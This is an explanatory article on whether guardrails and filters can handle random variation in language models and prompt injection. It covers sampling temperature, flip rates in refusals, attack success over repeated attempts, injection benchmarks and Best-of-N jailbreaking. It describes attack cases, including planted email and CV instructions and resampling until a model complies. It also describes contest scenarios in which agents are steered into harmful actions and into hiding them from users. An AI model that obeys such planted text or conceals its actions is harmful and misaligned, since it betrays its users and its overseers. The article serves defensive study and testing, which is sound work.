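# Can guardrails and output filters protect against random variation in language models and prompt injection?

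## What are guardrails, and what are they asked to protect against?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces words that are likely to follow it. Companies build chatbots, search assistants and office software on such models, and they want to limit what these products do. For example, a chatbot should not explain how to make a weapon, and a mail assistant should not send one customer's data to another. A guardrail is any measure meant to keep a model's behaviour within such limits. Guardrails range from training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests to a few lines of ordinary code that forbid an action outright. Many are filters, which are separate checks that examine a model's input, output or planned action and block or flag it.

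People ask guardrails to deal with two problems that come from the way language models work, and often treat the two as one. A model's output varies at random, so it may refuse a request today and answer the same request tomorrow. A model also takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, so a stranger can change what it does by hiding a sentence in an email.

### How a model picks its next word

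A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token according to them and adds it to the text. Because the draw is random, the same input can give different outputs. This variation is called stochasticity.

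A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the most probable token. The standard formula, as gentic.news' *Sampling Temperature* gives it, divides every score by the temperature T before applying softmax. Written out for a token i with score zᵢ:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a user sends a questionable request, and the reply can start with one of only three words. The scores here are invented, and a real vocabulary is much larger, but the arithmetic is the same.

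| First word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 4 | 84.4% | 98.0% |
| Sure | 2 | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| Well | 1 | 4.2% | 0.2% |

Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponential, which widens the gaps between scores. The share of replies that open with "Sure" drops from about one in nine to about one in 56, but not to zero. The opening word affects the rest of the reply because each new token depends on the ones before it. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, describes how a model that happens to open with a wrong "No" may go on to invent a justification for it. A reply that opens with "Sure" is also more likely to comply.

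Setting the temperature to zero, which by convention means always taking the most probable token, reduces random variation but does not eliminate it. According to ACM Queue, developers seldom use this setting because they want varied output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is chosen, and therefore all the text that follows.

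*The Unseen Variable* recounts a test in which the company's engineers ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open Qwen model and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the answers, all 1,000 were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found similar sensitivity to the number and version of the chips. Some developers cannot choose the temperature at all. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, notes that Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores any temperature a developer sends.

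Perfect repeatability would not by itself make a model's output safe or correct. If the most probable continuation of a request is harmful, a model at temperature zero will produce it every time. ACM Queue adds that a model may answer a question correctly for 99% of its plausible phrasings and incorrectly for the other 1%, even with no randomness in sampling.

### One stream of text

Before a model responds, the application assembles its input from the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's message and whatever the model's tools have fetched, such as web pages or emails. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this input as a single stream of tokens, with role tags marking which parts come from the system, the user or a tool. The tags also imply a ranking. The system prompt takes priority over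 the user's message, and the model should use tool output as information but never follow it as instructions.

The model has learned that ranking, but no mechanism enforces it. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that there is no distinction between data and instructions inside the model, which only predicts the next token. Ye and colleagues looked for the ranking directly by training small classifiers on models' internal states to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They found that the text's style affected the assigned role more than its tag did. If a command on a web page sounds like a user's request, the model represents it internally much as it would a real one.

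### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's own safety rules with an input that gets the model to break them, and is usually the one who wants the forbidden answer. In direct prompt injection, the user attacks an application's developer, for instance by typing something that makes a translation service print the developer's confidential instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks through text that the model will read later, and the victim is often the user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who never accesses the recruiter's system but hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

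Prompt injection was known before it had a settled name. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) describes how the company reported the attack privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and made the report public that September. On 13 May a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to a "prompt-injection attack", by analogy with a well-known attack on databases. The name spread in September, after Riley Goodside posted examples of GPT-3 following instructions hidden in text it was meant to translate. The programmer Willison (2022) proposed the term the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*; Willison (2025) later credited the Twitter user with coining it four months earlier. Within the week a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that answered any mention of remote work,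 and users soon got it to disclose its instructions and threaten the president. Willison at first hoped that model makers would offer separate inputs for instructions and data, but by April 2023 he thought this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing models. By then *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) had introduced indirect prompt injection, showing that a stranger could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat through the text of a web page. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing.

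People have never fully agreed on what "prompt injection" means. Willison (2024) complained that people use the term when they mean jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his definition, under which an attack counts as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology instead counted jailbreaks as a form of direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification. The distinction matters in practice because a filter trained to detect questions about explosives won't necessarily flag a polite request to forward an invoice, so a good score against jailbreaks is little evidence of protection against prompt injection.

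In some cases, the channel alone is not enough to classify an attack. Greshake and colleagues point out that an attacker can trick people into copying text from a website and pasting it into a chatbot. The attacker's text then arrives in the user's own message, even though the user is the victim.

### An email agent, step by step

An agent is a model that can take actions through tools. Suppose an office worker asks an email agent to summarise the morning's messages and answer the one about the quarterly meeting. In one of the messages, a stranger asks the agent to forward the worker's password-reset emails to an outside address.

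Email suits attackers because anyone who knows the address can put text in front of a mail assistant. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An ordinary mail assistant has all three. Greshake and colleagues noted that an assistant that can read and send mail could also pass a planted instruction on to other people's assistants, as a computer worm does.

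Two guardrails are in place before the worker types anything. The model's maker has trained it to refuse harmful requests (refusal training) and usually also to give less weight to instructions from tools. The developer has also written a system prompt, perhaps with an instruction to treat everything inside an email as passive data. ACM Queue recommends similar wording.

The worker's request then passes an input filter, which looks for forbidden topics or signs of a jailbreak and finds neither. The model calls its mail tool, which returns the messages. An input filter then has to check the messages too, since they contain text that the user did not write. This second check is easy to leave out. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues found that some products did not apply their input filtering to retrieved text.

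If the filter misses the planted line and the model follows it, the model still cannot send mail by itself. It writes a tool call, a structured request that names the sending function, the recipient and the text, and the surrounding software carries it out. Before that happens, a check on tool calls can compare the planned action with what the worker asked for. A good check would stop the model from forwarding password resets, because the worker asked only for a summary. Ordinary code can also enforce a rule at this point, such as refusing every recipient outside the company. Or the developer might give no sending tool to a model that reads strangers' mail. David C emphasizes rules like these more than keeping malicious text away from the model, and cites a principle from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's text should have only that party's privileges.

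An output filter checks the summary before the worker sees it and can hold back a password or a suspicious link. It can't recall an email that the agent has already sent, so agents also need checks on their actions.

Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a current filter, in which separate safety classifiers cover areas such as biology and cybersecurity. When a request is declined, the application receives a technically successful response that reports the refusal and names the policy area, so the developer has to write code to check for refusals. The developer can also have the request retried on another model.

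### Which guardrails are themselves probabilistic

Refusal training and the system prompt only shift the scores from which the software draws the next token. They make "Sorry" more likely, but the software can still draw a different token. Willison (2025) says nobody can be confident that telling a model to ignore planted instructions will work every time.

Most filters are models too. A classifier scores each text and blocks those above a threshold. It may well return the same verdict each time for the same text, but that verdict is a statistical guess and will be wrong for some texts. A language model that filters by writing out its judgement can also change its verdict between runs. Checks on tool calls may be models or plain code. A list of banned phrases is plain code and gives consistent results, but David C advises being wary of such lists because an attack can be rephrased in endless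 ways.

The rule about recipients gives the same result for the same tool call every time, because nothing in it is learned or random. But it can be consistently wrong: if it allows every address inside the company, a planted instruction can still get the payroll sent to the whole staff.

Tests of filters report two kinds of error, false positives and successful attacks. A false positive is a harmless input or output that the filter blocks or flags, such as a notice from the IT department asking staff to forward suspicious messages. Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but generally produces more false positives. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker gets the intended result. The two figures can differ widely. If testers make ten attempts in each of 100 scenarios, and 50 attempts succeed across 40 scenarios, the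 rate is 5% of attempts but 40% of scenarios.

### Failures by chance and failures by search

Random variation causes errors that nobody intends. In a hypothetical example from ACM Queue, a customer-service model receives an internal price list so that it can work out a discount, then copies the whole list into its reply to the customer. Such errors occur at random, and a developer can estimate how common they are by running ordinary requests many times and counting the errors. If a filter catches most of them in a fair sample, it will probably catch most of them next month, as long as the requests stay similar.

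If a model handles 1% of phrasings badly, that hardly matters to users who never happen on them, but an attacker will search for those phrasings and can send one that works to thousands of inboxes. A filter's average success against past attacks is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle the next one. Randomness also helps the attacker. Perez (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, observes that GPT-3's stochastic behaviour let an attacker keep trying variations until one worked, while the defender had to stop them all. But attackers usually fail along the way, so David C suggests that developers log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack while someone is still refining it.

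## How much does a model's safety behaviour change when the same request is repeated?

Random variation affects safety when a model refuses a request on one run and answers it on the next, but not when it only words the refusal differently. Larsen (2026) measured how often models switch between refusing and answering in *The Instability of Safety*, released in December 2025 and revised in October 2026. The study covers four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They have 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards.

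Larsen took 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and sent them without adding a jailbreak. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), giving 70,080 responses in total. A seed is the starting number for a random-number generator, so changing it normally changes the random draws. Another language model, the judge, labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer hedged with warnings, or full compliance.

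### The Safety Stability Index

To score a prompt, Larsen counts how many of its 20 responses received the most common label:

Safety Stability Index = (responses with the most common label) / 20

One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers. The most common label is "partial", so the index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, which means fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agree. A prompt flips if its responses don't all get the same label. The index measures only agreement, so twenty refusals and twenty full answers both score 1.

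| Model | Flips across all 20 runs | Unstable prompts | Flips at temperature 0 | Flips at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, changed label at least once in 20 repeats. Label changes became more common as the temperature rose. Compliance didn't follow the same pattern and was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen suspects that higher temperatures produce more muddled text that fails to engage with the request, which would not count as better safety.

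A flip can be as mild as a refusal that becomes a hedged partial answer. The average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, and to 17.8% when they were counted as compliance. About 13% of the combinations of prompt and model (454 of 3,504) produced at least one full answer in 20 runs, which is a more telling figure for someone worried about harmful output.

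### Copyright and noisy judges

Much of the instability concerns copyright. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 that asked for copyrighted material, of which 89.3% were unstable. By comparison, 22% of requests about hacking were unstable, and none of the 15 about self-harm were. Copyright's exact contribution is unclear because the unstable prompts in these categories add up to more than the paper reports for any single model. But the pattern makes sense, since reproducing a passage from a book is a borderline harm and training probably gives a model less clear guidance on it than on self-harm. The headline range of 18% to 28% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model's response to a dangerous request changes, though 22% of hacking requests is still a lot.

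The judge also makes errors. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses, character for character, to 154 of the requests, but the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them. Larsen had a second judge label the same responses for two of the models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the responses, and when Larsen kept only those, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. That drop doesn't measure judge error alone, because the responses the judges disagree on are often borderline ones where the model's behaviour really does vary.

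A judge's temperature can greatly affect the measured success rate of jailbreaks. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) had a judge assess each jailbreak's result up to ten times, and counted the jailbreak as successful only if every verdict was "harmful". Ten verdicts gave the same success rate as one when the judge ran at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 success rates fell by 15 to 54 percentage points, from 86% to 32% in the worst case. They used only ten prompts, so the sizes of these drops are rough. Larsen's main judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1, which likely accounts for some of the flips in the table.

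### Why temperature zero leaves some variation

Even at temperature zero, where the software draws nothing at random and the seed should make no difference, Llama gave the same text all five times for only 73.4% of Larsen's requests, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed controls the randomness of sampling but not the numerical variation caused by how servers batch requests.

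When a computer rounds as it adds, the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240. A model's scores come from very long sums of this kind. Thinking Machines points out that a chip given the same batch will repeat exactly the same result, so the variation comes from changes in the batch.

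Usually the difference is far too small to matter. In the company's run of 1,000 answers about the physicist Richard Feynman, the first 102 tokens were always identical. After that, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this noise, measured on several kinds of chip, was negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A clearly harmful request, where a refusal is almost certain, should therefore get the same result each time, but the result may vary when the model gives "Sorry" and "Sure" similar probabilities.

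*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports that batching alone rarely turns a refusal into an answer. Kadadekar ran the same prompts under different batch conditions on three very small models at temperature zero. Automatic scoring suggested that 0.51% of the safety results changed. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real, which puts the true rate at about 0.16%. Most of the others were refusals in different words. Across 15 models, the automatic figure ranged from zero to 2.39%, and changes from compliance to refusal were about twice as common as changes from refusal to compliance.

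These rates are well below Larsen's 5% to 12% at temperature zero. The two studies used different models, and Larsen's design allowed flips across five runs and between three labels. Even so, Kadadekar's review makes it likely that a good part of Larsen's temperature-zero figure comes from labelling.

Engineers can remove the batching effect by using calculations that do not depend on batch size. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the suspect cases, 22 changed label with ordinary serving software and none did with these calculations. This method is slower, and in a test by Thinking Machines, 1,000 short responses took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS, which works on the serving program SGLang, described a built-in version in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

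### Repeatable and still unsafe

A model still repeats its mistakes at temperature zero. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) found that 5.5% of a small Gemma model's responses failed at temperature zero and 7.6% failed at temperature 1. Failures included harmful answers and answers to requests that the model should have refused. If other models behave similarly, most failures come from the responses a model is most likely to give, and random sampling adds a smaller share. In a separate test with three runs per prompt, Broadwater found that a small group of prompts caused most of the failures, and several of them failed all three times.

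*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven kinds of prompt injection on AI agents that automatically review code contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The agents came from four providers, and each scenario was run five times. On GitHub, each scenario had the same outcome in all five runs, and every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. Five matching runs can't rule out an occasional exception. But the most serious weakness had little to do with chance, and a lower temperature would not fix it. The software around the agent loaded a settings file from a stranger's contribution and passed it to the agent as trusted instructions.

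Consistent refusal can also be a fault, if the model refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on requests with disguised lettering. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of the harmful requests. It also refused 99% of harmless requests on related subjects, up from 10% when the same requests were in ordinary lettering. A test that repeats only harmful requests would give such a model a nearly perfect score for both safety and stability, so the repeats need to include harmless requests too.

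### Larger models

Larsen does not establish whether larger models vary as much, and there is less evidence on them. Broadwater tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and two smaller models on about 225 prompts, with 100 runs per prompt at temperature zero and fewer at higher temperatures. On some prompts, the models alternated between refusing and complying even though nothing had changed. Models that looked about equally safe after three runs per prompt turned out to have failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

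*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested frontier models of 2025 on 300 requests that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, each worded in three ways. GPT-5.2 gave mixed results on 75 of the requests, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 on between 32 and 38, and Llama 3.1 405B on 18. Llama's low count reflects a strong general tendency to refuse. These figures aren't directly comparable with Larsen's because they mix the effect of wording with the effect of chance. Hardly any request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, but this is mostly because three versions can only give rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. It is therefore weak evidence for Gondil's conclusion that real ambivalence is rare.

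Greater size does not seem to make a model's decisions fully consistent. It is hard to tell whether the newest models vary less than Larsen's unless exactly the same requests are repeated on both.

### Injections that fail once and then succeed

The results of prompt injections vary from run to run in the same way. *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection* (Selvi, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, describes an early example. A planted instruction failed the first time but worked when Selvi sent the same text again. A tester used to database attacks would have concluded from the first failure that the application was safe. Repeating an attack can also produce a false success, because the model may invent a list of "secret instructions". Selvi therefore advises testers to repeat each attack and then verify any success.

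*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much repeating an attack raises its success rate. CAISI staff gave an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet five malicious tasks through injected text, such as running a harmful program or sending phishing emails. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every task had succeeded 57% of the time on each try, the average after 25 tries would have been almost 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder to trigger than others.

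That model is now old, but recent and much larger models show the same pattern. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested two open models with 230 and 750 billion parameters. They hid instructions in a business document and had an agent summarise it. They tried 24 combinations of model, malicious goal and wording, and ran each one 50 times from a fresh start. Thirteen never succeeded, and three succeeded only once. The most successful combination worked in 50% of runs, so a single test would have missed it half the time. The researchers read every transcript themselves, so inconsistent automated scoring can't explain the variation.

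### How many runs a safety test needs

Larsen measured how often a small sample of runs gives the same verdict as the majority of all 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, with runs pooled across temperatures, a single run agreed with the majority for 92.5% of prompts. At a fixed temperature, a single run agreed with the majority of five seeds for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Based on these results, Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt for a benchmark, and ten or more before a company deploys a model.

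The majority verdict is a lenient standard for safety, however. If a model refuses a request 12 times and answers it eight times, the majority verdict is "refuses", even though the model answers 40% of the time. A stricter approach is to calculate how high the failure rate could still be when every run has passed. If a prompt fails with probability p on each independent run, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably possible after n passes in a row.

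| Runs per prompt | Agreement with the majority (Larsen, pooled) | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 95% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 63% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 45% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 26% |
| 20 | 100% by construction | 14% |

Three runs look almost sufficient in the middle column, but we learn very little from them in the last one. The 13 injections that never worked in 50 runs could each still have a success rate of nearly 6%. It takes about 300 runs without a failure to show that a prompt fails less than 1% of the time.

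Testing each request only once can miss many harmful answers, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old and cautious model. With one response per request, none of their three scoring methods found a single success. They then collected 100 responses to each unchanged request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models. This time, a judging model found a harmful answer to half of the requests. A cruder method, which only looks for standard refusal phrases, counted all 50 as successes, although some of the responses were incoherent or off the subject. A judge also has 100 chances per request to make a mistake, so people need to check the successes it reports.

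Few testers can run every prompt hundreds of times, and they may not need to. Broadwater's estimates of failure rates stabilised after about 20 to 50 runs for most prompts. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) likewise reports that much of the gain comes from moving from a few responses to a moderate number. Running each of many varied prompts once gives a fair estimate of a model's average failure rate, since chance variation roughly cancels out across prompts. Repeated runs are useful for finding individual prompts that fail occasionally. It makes sense to repeat the requests where a single bad answer would do serious damage, using the same temperature and serving software as the product.

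## What do repeated attempts do to a small failure rate?

Repeating a request helps a tester find rare failures, and it helps an attacker in the same way. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p each time someone tries it, and therefore fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of another, the chance that all k of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so:

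P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 33.0% | 98.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | almost 100% |

The chance of at least one success grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts at first, then levels off as it nears 100%. For any small failure rate p, an attacker who makes 1/p attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Even at a failure rate of one in a thousand, someone who can automate a thousand attempts has better than even odds.

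The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the attack. A user trying to jailbreak a model can resend a request as often as the service allows, and sees every answer. Someone who plants instructions in emails usually can't see the model's answers, and a recipient who gets a hundred strange messages may notice them.

### Why the measured curve is flatter

The formula uses a single value of p, but a published success rate is an average over many scenarios, and some are much easier to attack than others. The three invented sets of scenarios below have the same average success rate on the first attempt, but their rates differ widely after repeated attempts.

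| Scenarios | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks work 0.4% of the time in every scenario | 0.4% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 33.0% |
| Attacks work 4% of the time in one scenario in ten, never in the rest | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 9.8% |
| Attacks work 20% of the time in one scenario in fifty, never in the rest | 0.4% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.0% |

In the bottom row, an attacker breaks nearly all the weak scenarios within ten tries, and further tries add little because nothing works on the other scenarios. In general, the success rate after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over the scenarios, where pᵢ is the success rate of a single attempt on scenario i. This expression rises steeply for small pᵢ and then flattens, so its average over the scenarios is never higher than its value at the average pᵢ (Jensen's inequality). For the same average pᵢ, unequal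 difficulty can therefore only lower the success rate after k attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure raises it, because pᵢ then increases from one attempt to the next.

The flattening can be large. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an older test by the security firm Gray Swan, which used very strong prompt injections. The injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case were equally difficult, the formula would give 38% after ten attempts, slightly above the actual rate, and 99% after 100, far above it.

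### A current benchmark

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it published a report on the model's tests, called a system card, that includes results on Gray Swan's newer benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan built the benchmark with Britain's AI Security Institute, the American CAISI and several model developers, and ran the tests itself. The benchmark has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen. Attackers plant text meant to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out private data, destroying files or moving money. Gray Swan chose the 1,804 attacks from public contests, picking ones that worked on several models.

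| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts: reported (predicted) | 15 attempts: reported (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% (1.0%) | 1.0% (1.5%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% (3.9%) | 4.8% (5.8%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% (5.8%) | 6.5% (8.6%) |

The predictions apply the formula to the one-attempt rate. All the reported figures are lower than predicted, as expected if the scenarios differ in difficulty, but some of the gap could come from rounding. Opus 5's 0.4% could be anything from 0.35% to 0.45%. At 0.35%, the formula predicts 3.4% after ten attempts, so the reported 3.6% doesn't clearly show that failures rise more slowly than the formula predicts. After 15 attempts, the reported 4.8% is below even the lowest prediction of 5.1%.

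For Fable 5.1, rounding probably explains the whole gap. The card also gives the counts, which add up to five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. At that rate the formula predicts 0.70% after ten attempts and 1.05% after 15, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. After 15 attempts, attacks had succeeded in 4.1% of cases in graphical computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. But with rates this low, even the weakest scenarios are far from levelling off, so the differences between scenarios barely pull the overall rate below the formula's prediction.

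These curves can't reliably be extended to 100 attempts, because different mixtures of scenarios would fit Opus 5's two results and give different rates at 100. For example, the invented set with one weak scenario in ten gives 3.4% and 4.6%, close to those results, and would reach about 10% after 100 attempts.

### Comparing developers on the benchmark

The most resistant model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Those gaps are too wide to be chance, but the test conditions differed. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their special safeguards against prompt injection, though with Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. It also didn't test one model, Qwen 3.8, on the computer-use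 scenarios, where Fable 5.1 was weakest.

Some of the results reported for Fable 5.1 came from the older Claude Opus 4.8, which received the request when a classifier detected possible cyberattack or biology content. This happened in 23% of all runs and about half of the coding runs. Attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs on Opus 4.8 and 4 of 5,471 runs on Fable 5.1. Anthropic concludes that the fallback does not weaken protection on this benchmark, but five successes are too few to reveal a moderate difference between the models.

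Contestants tailor their attacks to the models they face, which makes those models look worse. To make the comparison fairer, Anthropic reports results only for models that contestants had not attacked in the contests. The figures therefore measure how well a model resists attacks written for other models, and an attacker who targets the model directly should succeed more often. In the same card's tests, an automated attacker that trained on the scenarios and had 200 attempts at each succeeded far more often.

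A measured failure rate depends on the set of attacks as well as the model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the failure rates that Anthropic published for Opus 5 in July, of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. By September the first figure had doubled to 0.4% and the second had more than doubled to 4.8%. Anthropic had dropped some older models from the comparison, which let it include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The fallback to Opus 4.8 was also new, but the larger set of attacks is the more likely cause of the increase.

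Results for more recent models are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than the larger models in its family on the Gray Swan benchmark, and that most of the successful attacks again involved graphical computer use.

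### The contest behind the benchmark

The attacks come from a series of public contests that Gray Swan runs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

In each of the competition's 41 scenarios, an agent is partway through a harmless job, and the contestant writes part of the material it reads. In one, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the contestant writes the body of a marketing message. That text has to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, the text also has to make the agent hide what happened. A program checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model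 scores its final reply for concealment.

Contestants had some advantages over real attackers because they could see the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger. The models were also handicapped, since most ran without step-by-step reasoning ("thinking") and the organisers asked companies to switch off any filters. The results therefore measure how well training alone protects a model.

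Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% and Kimi K2 at 4.8%. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score nearly the same on a hard science test, so general ability explains little of the difference. The agents took the harmful action more often than these rates show, because an attack counted as a success only if the reply also passed the concealment check. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those counted as successes. The most resistant models took it in 1% to 3% of attempts.

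For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in a straight line as attempts accumulated. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) concludes from this that more effort always produces more breaks. That is true of the total, but the total includes repeated successes in the same scenario. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts over the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If attackers had spread them evenly and every scenario had been equally hard, a 0.5% success rate would have broken about 80% of the scenarios. They broke 13 of the 37, or 35%. The uneven spread of attempts explains part of the shortfall, but very likely most successes also came from a minority of weak scenarios. By comparison, attackers broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios.

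### Attacks that transfer

After the contest, the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a robust model worked on many other models. For example, the 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten the weak Qwen3 VL model never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. One attack template, with small wording changes, succeeded in 21 of the scenarios and against nine models.

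The formula is unreliable for estimating an attacker's chances because it assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same odds, but an attacker who has found an attack that works will reuse it. When the organisers reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models that they had originally beaten, at least half succeeded. The failures are consistent with the run-to-run variation that Larsen and others measured. So for Opus 4.5, the first success took about 200 attempts on average, and repeating it took about two. An attacker can also find a working attack on a different model, where nobody is watching, and then send the victim's system a single message.

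### Best-of-N

In the best-known study of persistence in jailbreaking, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues sent a model many versions of one harmful request until one got a harmful answer. Each version had small random changes to how it was written. With up to 10,000 versions per request, they succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method needs no skill and no access to the model's internals.

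They also found that the success rate S followed a regular pattern as the number of versions N grew, which they described with a power law:

−log S(N) ≈ a × N⁻ᵇ

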